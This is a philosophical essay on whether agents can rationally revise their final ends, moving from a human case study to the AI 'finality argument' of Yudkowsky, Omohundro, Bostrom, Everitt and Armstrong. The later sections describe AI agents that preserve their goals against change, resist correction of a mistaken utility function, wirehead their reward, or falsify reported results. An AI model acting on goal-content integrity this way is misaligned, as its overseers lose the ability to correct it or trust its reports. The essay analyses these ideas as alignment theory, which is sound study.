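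The change is small, though, because every specification of helping the sick is still a way of helping the sick. Kate can't use specification to conclude that she should care about something else. Garver's review of Richardson's book, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more attractive the more he sees of medicine. He drops his original end for one he now thinks better, and specification alone can't explain what makes it better. It can't even determine which specification Kate should adopt. The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* observes that a person's other ends, some of them in conflict, bear on how she should specify any one of them.

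### Making ends fit together

Suppose Kate has been a transplant surgeon for fifteen years. She has a daughter whom she hardly sees, and she has come to think that her hospital pushes frightened patients into operations that won't help them. She cares about surgery, her daughter and honesty for their own sake, and she can't do right by all three if she keeps living as she has. She leaves transplant surgery for a small clinic, and after a while she no longer sees anything admirable in the career she once wanted.

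Premise 3 of the puzzle is wrong about this case. Kate judged one of her ends by the others and gave it up, but she had never done transplants for her daughter's sake or as a means to being honest. An end can conflict with another end without having served it. Anyone who has several final ends can therefore judge one of them by the rest.

Richardson develops this into a general account of justification, in which we justify a practical decision by showing how our other commitments support it. He rejects a pyramid in which a few self-evident principles at the top justify everything below. If any commitments are self-evident, he thinks, they are likely to be specific ones scattered throughout the system. Kate, for example, may be more certain that she shouldn't have missed her daughter's operation than she is of any principle about work and family. According to Garver, Richardson uses the same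 point against the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted practical reason to start from a few very general axioms.

Sidgwick also thought that we can choose rationally between conflicting values only if we can measure them on one scale. In *Is commensurability a prerequisite of rational choice?* (1994), another chapter of the book, Richardson adapts a case from Kant in which you must either stay at an enlightening philosophy lecture or go home to dinner with your family. Richardson thinks it is narrow-minded to assume, as many people do, that you need a common measure of the two to choose rationally.

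Their disagreement affects whether Kate has revised anything. If she always had a scale that gave fixed weights to surgery, her daughter and honesty, then her one final end was to get the highest total, and she has only learnt which life achieves it. Someone who writes every agent's goal as a utility function would describe Kate this way. Richardson's account requires that she had no such scale beforehand and settled how much each end mattered while deliberating. That seems to be how people make such decisions. But an observer who saw only Kate's choices could usually find some scale that fitted them, so the observer couldn't tell from the choices alone which description is correct.

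Coherence also leaves open which end should be revised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a man who intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He can become coherent by forming the intention to kill, but also by giving up his intention to stay in power. Kate, too, could have restored harmony by deciding that honesty matters less than she thought. Richardson can say that her firmest commitments determine which end to revise, but that only helps if those commitments are good. In *Ultimate ends*, he invents two people who reason their way to an ultimate end, and he acknowledges a related suspicion that his argument is circular because both begin with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments.

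On this account, there is no fixed point at which reasons run out. In a passage that Garver quotes, Richardson holds that the person deliberating "declares closure", and that no ultimate principle does it for her. Garver notes that some people won't welcome this. Someone who holds an end for reasons can later find reasons to give it up, so a believer may think it safer to hold her ends without reasons.

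### The end of having something to live for

In Schmidtz's own version of the story, the teenage Kate wants a career but doesn't yet want to help the sick or do anything else in particular. Schmidtz calls her goal a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate chooses surgery in order to settle on a career, but once she has chosen it, she can pursue it for its own sake.

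A person can choose a final end for the sake of something else, because the reasons for choosing an end are separate from the reasons for pursuing it. Schmidtz says that he might have nurtured his love of writing partly because good things happen to academics who love to write. It doesn't follow that he will lose interest in writing when he retires. To tell a means from a final end chosen in this way, we can check whether the person still has reason to pursue it once the other end disappears. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. Her teenage wish to settle on a career disappeared once she fulfilled it, but she still has her reasons for operating.

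We can still ask what justifies wanting a career. Schmidtz answers that it is one way of finding things to live for, and that finding them strengthens our natural will to survive. Survival then stops being an end that Kate merely happens to have, because she needs to stay alive to pursue the things she lives for. The justification is circular, and no end in it is simply given. Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because each link is an empirical claim about human psychology, such as the claim that people with nothing to live for care less about staying alive.

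He accepts a version of Frankfurt's point that we need some settled cares before we can choose ends, but he denies that those cares have to last. Adulthood depends on childhood, for example, yet we outgrow childhood. He compares our first ends to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind, rather than to the foundations of a building.

Kate also needs a way to compare ends, since any career would satisfy her wish to have one. Schmidtz suggests several things to look for, but doesn't claim that they add up to a procedure. One is a sense of competence. Kate gets this from surgery but will never get it from jazz guitar, which she loves playing, because her friends find her playing intolerable. An end should also be demanding without being overwhelming, and it helps if other people depend on us. If none of this picks out a best option, Kate can reasonably choose one and hope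 to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car eventually does better to buy one of several good cars than to keep comparing them.

These standards can count against an end even when the person who has it is perfectly happy. Schmidtz imagines a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. His choices have made him someone who is satisfied with them, but he may have less to live for than he could have had. If Kate saw that surgery was having this effect on her, she would have a reason to give it up as a final end, or at least to adopt others as well.

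Schmidtz says explicitly that he has shown how final ends can be rational as choices, not how they can be rational in themselves. In his example, Kate should choose a career in surgery because of what having that end does for her life. The devoted gangster from Cohen's objection to Korsgaard could say the same of the Mafia, because his work is difficult and he is good at it, his family depends on him, and he would die for the code. So a person can choose an end well by these standards even if the end itself is bad.

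### Working towards a value one does not yet grasp

*The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), sets out a difficulty for people who want to change themselves and not just be gripped by something. If a person's new values continue the ones she already has, she hasn't really changed herself. If they break with her old values, the change looks like something that happened to her, not something she did.

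Callard's solution is that people can acquire a value by gradually learning to see it. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), an earlier essay, gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. She knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Her reason for going to concerts is "proleptic", meaning it anticipates a reason she can't yet fully state. Part of it appeals to her as she is now, and the rest depends on the value she is trying to appreciate. *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of the book, explains how this applies to becoming a parent. People imagine life as parents and spend time with children before they decide, and saying "let's go for it" is only one step in a longer change.

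Suppose Kate at nineteen admires an aunt who is a surgeon. She likes the thought of being needed, but suspects that her aunt sees something in the work that she doesn't. She volunteers on a ward and finds it mostly dull, but stays because she thinks the dullness may come from her inexperience. Schmidtz's Kate would be satisfied with any career that came to matter to her, but this Kate is trying to learn what is good about caring for patients, so she would have failed if she ended up loving surgery for the salary.

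If Callard is right, Strawson's regress argument fails because he wrongly assumes that a person must have her standard before she chooses by it. The aspiring Kate judges her present self by a value she doesn't fully have yet, and only later can she properly explain what she was doing. She doesn't need an earlier standard from which the new value follows.

Ordinary reasons, such as Kate's trust in her aunt and her curiosity, might well explain why she goes onto the ward. They explain less well why she would be dissatisfied if she kept taking her aunt's word for it and never came to see the point herself. This weakens the sceptical claim that ordinary reasons are enough to explain what she does.

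Self-deception is a more troubling possibility. A recruit to a cult may also find the early meetings dull, blame himself, persevere, and announce a year later that he finally understands. He would describe his progress just as Kate describes hers. We can say that Kate learnt something and he didn't only if medicine has a value that doesn't depend on her coming to care about it. Otherwise each of them has only acquired a new taste, and Callard's account gives us no way to distinguish her revision from his indoctrination.

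### Two views of where reasons come from

In all these stories Kate has a reason to change an end, but philosophers disagree about whether such reasons must start from what she already cares about. Hume thought that a desire could be unreasonable only in the loose sense of resting on a false belief, and that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Bernard Williams defended a more generous version of this view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the decision to do it by sound deliberation from her existing motivations, which include her loyalties and projects as well as her desires. Suppose Kate's parents tell her that she has a reason to study medicine because the family has always produced doctors. If nothing she cares about would lead her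 there even after full reflection, Williams would say that they are wrong.

Williams counted as deliberation not only finding means but also working out what would make for an entertaining evening and deciding which of two conflicting projects matters more. Specification and coherence therefore fit his view well, and Richardson says he accepts "a generalized internalism about reasons for action". Schmidtz's account is compatible even with a strict reading of Hume, because it treats each choice as a means to something the agent already wants.

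Fehige describes another way someone with only Humean reasons can change direction. On his view, something matters to a person if she would be pleased when she represented it to herself fully and calmly, undisturbed by other thoughts. Kate might have wanted to be a surgeon because she pictured the job as it looks on television. When she pictures it accurately, including the night shifts and having to face patients' relatives, she feels nothing. She learns that surgery never mattered to her in the way she thought. This corrects a belief about herself, and it would be a stretch to call it revising a final end.

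The other view is that some ends are worth having whether or not anything a person already cares about leads to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows he need only press a button. He ought to press it if his reasons depend on his strongest desires, but presumably not if they depend on what is really of value. Wiggins finds something like the second view in Aristotle, who held that we wish for things because we think them good, and not the other way round.

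Both views face a problem. Humeans have to say that a madman with perfectly coherent desires has no reason to give up his war, however strong our reasons to stop him. Their opponents can say that he has one, but Williams would ask what difference it makes. He thought a reason must be able to explain what someone does, and a reason that connects with nothing in the madman's mind could never explain his taking his hand off the button. The opponents can answer that a better reasoner would see the reason and be moved by it, but this brings back the question of whether moral insight guarantees moral motivation.

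The autonomy claim doesn't obviously require reasons that are independent of what an agent cares about. A person with only Humean reasons, which depend on what she already cares about, could revise every one of her final ends over a lifetime, a few at a time, and each change could be her own. But she could do so only because she has several final ends, or vague ones. An agent with a single precise end would have nothing to specify, no conflict to resolve, and no maieutic end unless it also wanted something more to live for. Nothing it already cared about would count against its goal. It could revise that goal for a reason only if there are reasons independent of what it cares about and they could move it. Writers on artificial intelligence had this kind of agent in mind when they later used the regress to argue that a machine would keep its goal.

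### Changing utilities instead of beliefs

Formal decision theory would equally allow an agent to respond to new evidence by changing only its utilities or only its probabilities, as Vassend points out in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* (2021). Decision theorists' ideal agent changes only its probabilities, which might seem to support the Humeans.

A small calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose Kate is choosing between surgery and law and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she has the talent for surgery. A surgical career is worth 100 to her if she has the talent and 0 if she doesn't, while a legal career is worth 60 either way. Surgery has an expected utility of 50, so she prefers law. Then she does very well in a practical course and raises that probability to 0.8. The expected utility of surgery is now 80, while that of law is still 60, so she switches.

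She could have reached the same choice without changing her probabilities. Suppose she keeps them at 0.5, but multiplies the utility of each outcome in which she has the talent by 1.6 (which is 0.8 divided by 0.5) and of each outcome in which she doesn't by 0.4 (which is 0.2 divided by 0.5). The scores come out as before:

Surgery: 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 0 = 80

Law: 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 24 = 60

Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, so changing a probability can have the same effect on it as changing a utility.

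This shows that expected utility theory doesn't require agents to keep their utilities fixed, so anyone who thinks rational agents must do so needs a further argument. But the calculation doesn't show that Kate has revised a final end. She cares about the two careers exactly as she did before, and the new numbers are just an odd way of recording what she has learnt about her talent.

Vassend also makes the bolder claim that there are good arguments for updating utilities in the light of evidence and that nothing justifies updating only beliefs. A Humean can answer that evidence gives us reason to change a belief because beliefs can be false, whereas Kate's exam results can't make her desire to be a lawyer false. Someone who believes in independent reasons can reply that evidence, such as fifteen years' experience on a transplant ward, may also show that an end is less worthwhile than it seemed.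 The formula can't settle this disagreement, because Kate can use it to choose a career only after she has decided how much each one is worth to her.

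## The argument that a rational agent keeps its final goal, 2001 to 2016

An agent with a single precise goal cares about nothing that could count against that goal. Between 2001 and 2016, several researchers in AI argued for something stronger. They held that such an agent has a positive reason to keep its goal, because giving the goal up would be a bad way to achieve it. Totschnig later named this the finality argument. It has three premises:

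1. A rational agent takes whichever action best serves the final goal it has when it chooses.
2. Changing its final goal is one of the actions it can take or refuse.
3. An agent that changes its final goal will usually do less for the old goal afterwards.

It follows that a rational agent will usually decline to change its final goal. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, has a reason to keep wanting them even if it doesn't think the goal is a good one, because wanting them is a very effective way to get them. Under premise 1, the agent makes this choice according to the goal it holds at the time, an assumption that critics questioned in 2025 and 2026.

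### Gandhi's reason to stay good

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted to design an AI that would stay benevolent while rewriting its own code. He calls final goals supergoals and instrumental goals subgoals, and says a subgoal has only the value it inherits. In his example, an AI values one event at 14.81 and estimates that a second event has an 83% chance of leading to it, so the second event is worth 12.29. If the first event's value falls to 10.06, the second's falls to 8.35. Subgoals therefore change whenever the world does, but a supergoal doesn't inherit its value, so it can't lose it in this way.

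People most often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if a subgoal displaced the supergoals. For example, an AI might take up curiosity because it is useful for helping people, then find curiosity more interesting than helping people. He replied that the AI would need to measure how interesting each goal was and use that measure to decide whether to rewrite its supergoals. He asked where the measure would have come from, and how the AI could have come to use it instead of its supergoals for such decisions. His reply used the old puzzle about standards to explain why a machine's goal would last.

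He advised against trying to stop an AI from altering its goals. He said the AI should have full access to them and see for itself that a bad alteration would be bad. He pointed out that Gandhi was capable of choosing to be evil but had no reason to, because Gandhi cared about people and they would have been hurt.

Later versions of the example add a pill. In Arbital's version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people, and he knows what it does. He expects that he would commit murders if he took it, which he now regards as bad, so he refuses. He might be delighted with his life after taking it, but he isn't trying to make his future self happy. The paperclip machine would likewise refuse to start promoting the welfare of sentient creatures, because fewer paperclips would result.

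The Gandhi example is persuasive partly because we approve of Gandhi's values. JoJo, the dictator's son who grew up to be a torturer, would for the same reason refuse a pill that made him kind, and few people would admire him for it. The finality argument must apply equally to both refusals, because it is also meant to cover an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips.

A pill also changes a person's goals without giving her a reason to change them, just as Beth's brainwashers did. Someone who refuses the pill may still be open to persuasion. Gandhi would have a similar reason not to read a book if he had seen it turn every other reader into a murderer. But he usually can't tell whether an argument will persuade him until he has heard it, and by then he may already agree with it.

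In 2001 Yudkowsky argued against arbitrary changes of goal, but he wanted his AI to be open to changes that its existing values would support. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and that his own philosophy "changes, and improves, but it remains altruistic".

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) generalized the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would share certain tendencies, including protecting their utility functions, unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies.

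He explained why in a talk that year, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a chess robot. If the robot improves its own algorithms, it plays better for the rest of its existence, but a mistake that subtly alters its goal may make it behave badly, by its present standard, for just as long. So it has reason to study itself closely before it edits anything, and to write its goal down explicitly, since later versions of the robot will make edits of their own. Otherwise, a machine that loves books might become one that burns them, through a chance mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist. Omohundro said the best way to maximise your utility "is to maximize your utility, not some other utility". He allowed a few odd exceptions, in which an agent would serve its present goal by changing it.

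Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to an attempt to make the robot care about checkers as well as chess. The robot resists because it would then play less chess, even though nobody has asked it to give up chess or value it less. On this argument, gaining a final goal can be as unwelcome as losing one, whereas people gain final goals all the time and seldom see the new ones as a threat to the old.

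Omohundro also had to explain why an AI would have a utility function to protect. He used the expected utility theorem from economics, under which an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximises some utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without reaching anywhere they like better. Competitors can find such weaknesses and profit from them. A machine that can inspect its own design would try to remove even weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

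This argument supports having consistent preferences at any one time better than it supports keeping the same preferences over time. An agent that prefers to live in Memphis this year and Chicago next year doesn't have circular preferences in either year. It will pay for two moves, and it may regret the first. But whether it wasted its money depends on whether we judge by this year's preferences or next year's, so we can't use the cost of the moves to show that it should have kept its original preferences.

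According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Bostrom then defended the importance of these drives in the form of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. In his 2012 paper, he called one of these instrumental goals goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to work for its present goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He thought that for software, keeping its goals could matter more than survival. The chess robot's goal is not set back at all if the owner installs an exact copy on a faster computer and then erases the original, but it is almost entirely defeated if the robot survives and comes to care only about checkers.

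### Two ways of scoring the future

The finality argument requires the agent to judge its whole future by the utility function it has now. We can write the value of an action a as:

Present scoring: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U_now(o)

Here U_now is the agent's present utility function. The probability of each outcome o takes account of what the agent will do after a, including what it will do with a new goal. But an agent could instead score each outcome by whatever function it will have by then:

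Later scoring: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U_a(o)

U_a is the function the agent will have if it does a. When no action changes the agent's goal, the two formulas are the same.

Suppose the paperclip machine will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it switches to collecting stamps, it will make 50 paperclips from the wire already on its machines and collect 3,000 stamps. Its present function counts paperclips, and its new one would count stamps. If it scores both options with its present function, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 50, so it keeps the goal. If it scores each option with the function it would have after choosing that option, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 3,000, so it switches.

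The later score depends on how many points the new function gives for a stamp. Multiplying a whole utility function by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so a collector that counts each stamp as 0.1 makes the same choices about stamps as one that counts each as 1. But if the new function counts each stamp as 0.1, switching is worth only 300 and the machine keeps making paperclips. Present scoring avoids this problem because it uses the same function throughout.

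Now suppose the machine could adopt a function that gives 1,000,000 points to every outcome, whatever happens. After adopting it, the machine would have nothing left to achieve, and we can assume it would again stop at 50 paperclips. Present scoring values the change at 50, so the machine refuses. Later scoring values it at 1,000,000, so the machine accepts. It would even accept an attempt with only a 1% chance of success:

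Later scoring: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990

Present scoring: 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 990.5

Limiting the points a function can give doesn't help. If every function must give scores between 0 and 1, the easy function can give 1 to everything, and no other function can give a higher score.

Yudkowsky drew the same distinction without the formulas when he discussed whether an AI would "bliss out". He wrote that an ordinary goal system chooses whatever it predicts will best fulfil its current supergoals, regardless of how fulfilled a future goal system would report being. Omohundro compared the danger to the behaviour of rats that ignored food and sex to press a button wired to their pleasure centres. The chess robot can raise its utility by increasing an internal count of games won if its utility function refers to that count, but not if the function refers to games actually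 won. Both writers relied on the designer to give the machine the right kind of goal.

### Everitt's three agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). On each turn, their agent acts in the world and can also choose the utility function or the policy it will have on the next turn. A policy is a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. The utility function gives each turn a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores, weighting each turn γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

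In their example, a very intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves, and its utility is the reward it gets for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command would make its utility function always return 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future.

A hedonistic agent, in their terminology, scores each future turn by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent scores every turn by its present utility function, but assumes that changing itself won't change the policy it follows. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a change to itself would affect its later moves.

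Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's reward now averages 0.5 a turn, for a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it typed the command, it would stop trying to win and its reward would average 0.02. Counting from the turn after the command, the three agents would value their options as follows:

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
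| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.2 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, they assume that it can adopt a function that gives 1 to everything. Adopting this function on every turn then has the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), even if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its conduct. Afterwards, the agent might be indifferent to being shut down, or it might aim only to survive so that it keeps getting perfect scores.

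The result for the ignorant agent assumes that its beliefs, utilities and policies all depend on what has happened in the world and not on its record of self-modification. Two plans that differ only in how the agent modifies itself then have the same value. The agent therefore has no reason to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and might ruin itself by accident.

For the realistic agent, they again assume that its beliefs and its original utility function don't depend on past modifications, and they also assume that it starts with an optimal policy. They prove that any policy it later adopts will choose as well as the original policy would have, judged by the original utility function. An optimal policy won't hand over to a successor that would choose worse after some possible observation. Every possible observation has a probability above zero in their model, so doing so would have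 a strictly lower expected value than handing back to the original policy. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor.

This doesn't require the agent to dislike changing itself. It can still rewrite its code to run faster, and it may even adopt a policy that would choose badly in situations it will never reach. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes.

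They admit it is nearly tautological that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, because they define it as an agent that maximises that function. Their results add a clear account of what goal preservation depends on. The agent must foresee what a modification would do and judge the future by its current function. They assume the agent has this foresight and leave it to later work to explain how an agent would learn what its modifications do.

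The results also make it harder to claim that rationality alone leads an agent to keep its goal. A hedonistic agent that predicts its own behaviour correctly makes no factual mistake and maximises its value function perfectly, but it abandons chess. A defender of the finality argument can reply that chess was never the agent's final goal, and that its final goal was always a high score, which it still pursues. That may be the best description of the agent, but it makes the conclusion less useful, because someone who has written a utility function about chess can't infer that the machine will keep playing chess until she knows how the machine uses the function.

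Even a realistic agent may disappoint its designers. If the original utility function was a mistake, the agent will resist any attempt to correct it. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learnt what people value, the agent may modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since this would corrupt the agent's information without changing its utility function.

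### Armstrong on keeping almost any goal

The finality argument also supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any goal, where intelligence means efficiency in achieving goals. Like Bostrom, he excludes goals that concern the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act intelligently.

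His argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs impossible amounts of computation but pursues whatever reward signal it receives as well as any agent could. Armstrong imagines giving such an agent the task of designing an AI that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G must think that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even with a million years and a strong motive to succeed. Because Armstrong counts a society as an agent too, they must also say that a rich and determined society couldn't achieve G itself, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

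He then describes two ways someone might build such agents. A programmer could combine an intelligent component that wants to survive with a simple component that threatens it, just as a person with a gun to her head will put all her intelligence into filing papers or walking dogs. Or the programmer could connect a human-level AI that has goal G to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions accurately. The AI would ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G.

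These constructions make it hard to deny that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, but they are less convincing about whether it would keep that goal. The threatened component pursues G only to stay alive, although Armstrong suggests that a humanlike one would soon adopt G for its own sake, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. The AI with the oracle could ask whether G was worth pursuing, and the construction doesn't settle what it would do with the answer. Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time.

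Armstrong uses the finality argument against convergence, the view that every superintelligence humans could build would end up with one of a few goals, such as acting morally. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be "before it started feeding the hungry". Builders with goal G would achieve less of it if their AI's goals changed as it became more intelligent, so they would try to prevent the change. An AI with goal G that was improving itself would do so for the same reason. Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely because it requires these efforts to fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the builders or the AI knew about the danger and took every precaution.

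He also asks why the failures should all lead to the same few goals. If builders can't get the goal they aim for, we might expect their machines to end up with many different goals by accident. A believer in moral truth can answer that some goals really are better than others, and that if intelligent agents can see this, they might all settle on the better ones. But she would still have to show that moral insight would motivate a machine built not to care about morality.

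### What the argument leaves open

The finality argument gives an agent a reason not to change its goal, but the agent may still be able to change it. Yudkowsky's Gandhi was able to become evil. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate their agent's powers by letting it modify itself in almost any way on any turn, then prove that a realistic agent won't make the harmful modifications. Their result counts against the use claim, but not against the autonomy claim or the intelligence claim.

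But the realistic agent doesn't have the full capacity to revise its goals. It can replace its utility function, but it has no standard for judging the function itself to be bad. Gandhi presumably did have such standards, since he could think about whether non-violence was right and might have changed his mind. Both refuse the pill, so we can't tell from the refusal whether an agent can judge its own goals.

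The argument also assumes that the agent has a definite goal. Arbital's entry shows why this matters by considering a parallel argument about beliefs. If you think the sky is green, you might refuse to become someone who thinks it is blue, because you think your future self would be wrong. By this reasoning, nobody should ever change her mind. The entry answers that someone who thinks the sky is probably green also thinks it might be blue, so she expects to be right more often if she looks and believes what she sees. But the paperclip machine doesn't expect to get more paperclips by letting an observation decide whether it keeps wanting them.

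This is a good answer for an agent with no doubts about its goal. But someone who thinks medicine is probably worth devoting her life to, and that she might be wrong, is much like the person who looks at the sky. She has a reason to spend time on a hospital ward and let the experience affect what she pursues. Her real final goal could be described as doing whatever is worthwhile, which she never revises, but a goal that general would allow her to change almost everything about her life.

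If a utility function can be about anything, we can also easily find one that an agent never changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the standard model without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility to whatever the policy does. For example, someone who abandons every cause after a year perfectly maximises a function that rewards doing so. The finality argument can therefore predict behaviour only if we can identify the agent's goal separately from its behaviour, as we can when the goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world.

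Human beings may not have a final goal. Yudkowsky saw no clear way to say whether a person's supergoals are her declared principles, her emotions, or pleasure and pain. Early AI systems may not have one either. Omohundro expected that designers might bury the systems' goals in complicated algorithms, and that the systems would then have to work out what those goals were. If several interpretations fit the algorithm equally well, the machine can't choose between them by aiming to preserve its old goal.

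Finally, an agent can lose its goal without choosing to, as Dennis later emphasised for agents that reason imperfectly. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes an AI that improves itself haphazardly at first. Most of its changes make it more capable, but some may also shift its values. When it later becomes intelligent enough to improve itself reliably, its values stay fixed for good. Such an AI would be least able to protect its goal while it was making the most mistakes. Once it could protect a goal, the finality argument would give it a reason to keep whatever goal it then had, even one that resulted from a programming error.

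## The argument that general intelligence brings the power to change goals, 2012 to 2020

According to the finality argument, an agent's beliefs change as it learns, but the goal by which it judges everything stays the same. Between 2012 and 2020, several critics disputed this separation between goals and beliefs. They argued that an intelligence able to think about anything could also think about its own goal, and that what it learnt about the world would change what it pursued.

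### Deutsch on criticising one's own goals

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computation, made the boldest of these arguments. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he objected to the idea that thinking is mainly prediction. The forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that we also think about right and wrong, about fears and aspirations, and "about thinking itself". An intelligence that thinks about all these things would almost certainly notice its own goals.

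Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, explained why he expects a general intelligence to change its goals. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Nobody knows beforehand what a good explanation will look like, so the search for one has no predetermined objective. He writes that objectives are "ideas like any others", which a thinker invents and improves during the search.

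He contrasts this with chess programs. Since Alan Turing designed the first one in 1948, programmers have improved them by focusing them ever more narrowly on moves likely to win. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn to win at chess too, but it might choose not to, or aim for an interesting position instead of a winning one, or invent a new game. Nobody could prove from its initial state that it would never have a particular thought. Deutsch later told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

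But an agent can have original ideas while its goal stays fixed. One of Deutsch's examples in 2012 was dark matter, which physicists can't yet explain. Programmers who listed the acceptable explanations in advance would already have thought of them, so their program couldn't come up with a new one. A commenter in the forum thread replied that a program could generate hypotheses and test them against the data, and another answered that testing every possible hypothesis isn't workable. Whoever is right, the first commenter's program might find an explanation nobody had thought of, even though its objective of fitting the data is fixed. Similarly, a mathematician can spend thirty years on one theorem and have original ideas about how to prove it.

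An agent can also criticise a goal without giving it up. The paperclip machine might consider the idea that human lives matter more than paperclips and reject it because acting on it would lead to fewer paperclips. A follower of Popper can reply that criticism doesn't need a highest standard. When two ideas conflict, either may be mistaken, so the machine might reject its paperclip goal instead. That is roughly what happened to Kate when surgery conflicted with her other ends. But it could happen to the machine only if its goal were one idea among many, with no authority over the rest. Defenders of the finality argument have in mind a machine whose utility function ranks all its other ideas and is not itself ranked by anything.

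Deutsch thinks a machine designed that way would be bad at thinking. The more we force someone's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel", he says, the worse it handles unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is that for hundreds of thousands of years, prehistoric people had brains with the same potential as ours but invented almost nothing, because their cultures trained children to dread any new behaviour. He therefore expects a failed AGI project to end in stagnation rather than a planet of paperclips.

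If his history is right, general intelligence doesn't guarantee a working ability to revise goals, because an upbringing can suppress that ability for a lifetime. Those cultures suppressed novelty of every kind, whereas the paperclip machine would welcome any new method that made more paperclips. Prehistory is therefore much weaker evidence about such a machine than about minds that fear new ideas.

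Deutsch also says that making an AGI that can't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who can't choose his own path in life. He may be right, and that would be a reason to give machines the ability to revise their goals, but it doesn't show that they would have it anyway.

### Is human change an ability or a flaw?

Totschnig begins his case against the finality argument with two objections that he finds inconclusive. One is that humans sometimes change their ultimate goals, so it's unclear why a machine couldn't. Defenders of the argument reply that such changes result from a flaw. They say evolution left us with a jumble of instincts and social influences, none of which is permanently dominant, and our goals change when a different one becomes stronger. On this view, the woman who left her cause never had a truly final goal. Defenders say a machine doesn't have to have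 this flaw, because its makers can program it properly.

A year later, Häggström described the flaw as a lack of self-knowledge. People are obsessed with the meaning of life, he says, because they don't clearly know what they ultimately want. So they try out goals more or less haphazardly until one resonates with them, and they are easy targets for anyone who wants to influence them. The paperclip machine knows its goal and won't be distracted from it. Häggström says an addict who robs his old mother to pay for his next shot of heroin is among the closest human examples of such dedication.

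He had already raised the question in his 2019 paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, which lists human motivations as one of four places where the theory behind the finality argument might be weak.

His description of people trying goals until one resonates leaves out what makes them accept some goals and reject others. Perhaps everyone has a hidden final goal and slowly discovers it. In that case, a person who knew herself perfectly would never change direction, and the woman who left her cause had misread herself for years. Or perhaps there was nothing for her to discover until she had thought about it, and more self-knowledge wouldn't have kept her from changing. Her story, like most real ones, fits both explanations.

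The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it switched, its goal must always have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, and then pursuing that one. If we describe goals this way, no final goal can ever change. But even after watching a machine make paperclips for ten years, we can't tell whether its goal includes the extra clause, and we need to know that to judge how dangerous the machine is. Häggström concedes that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

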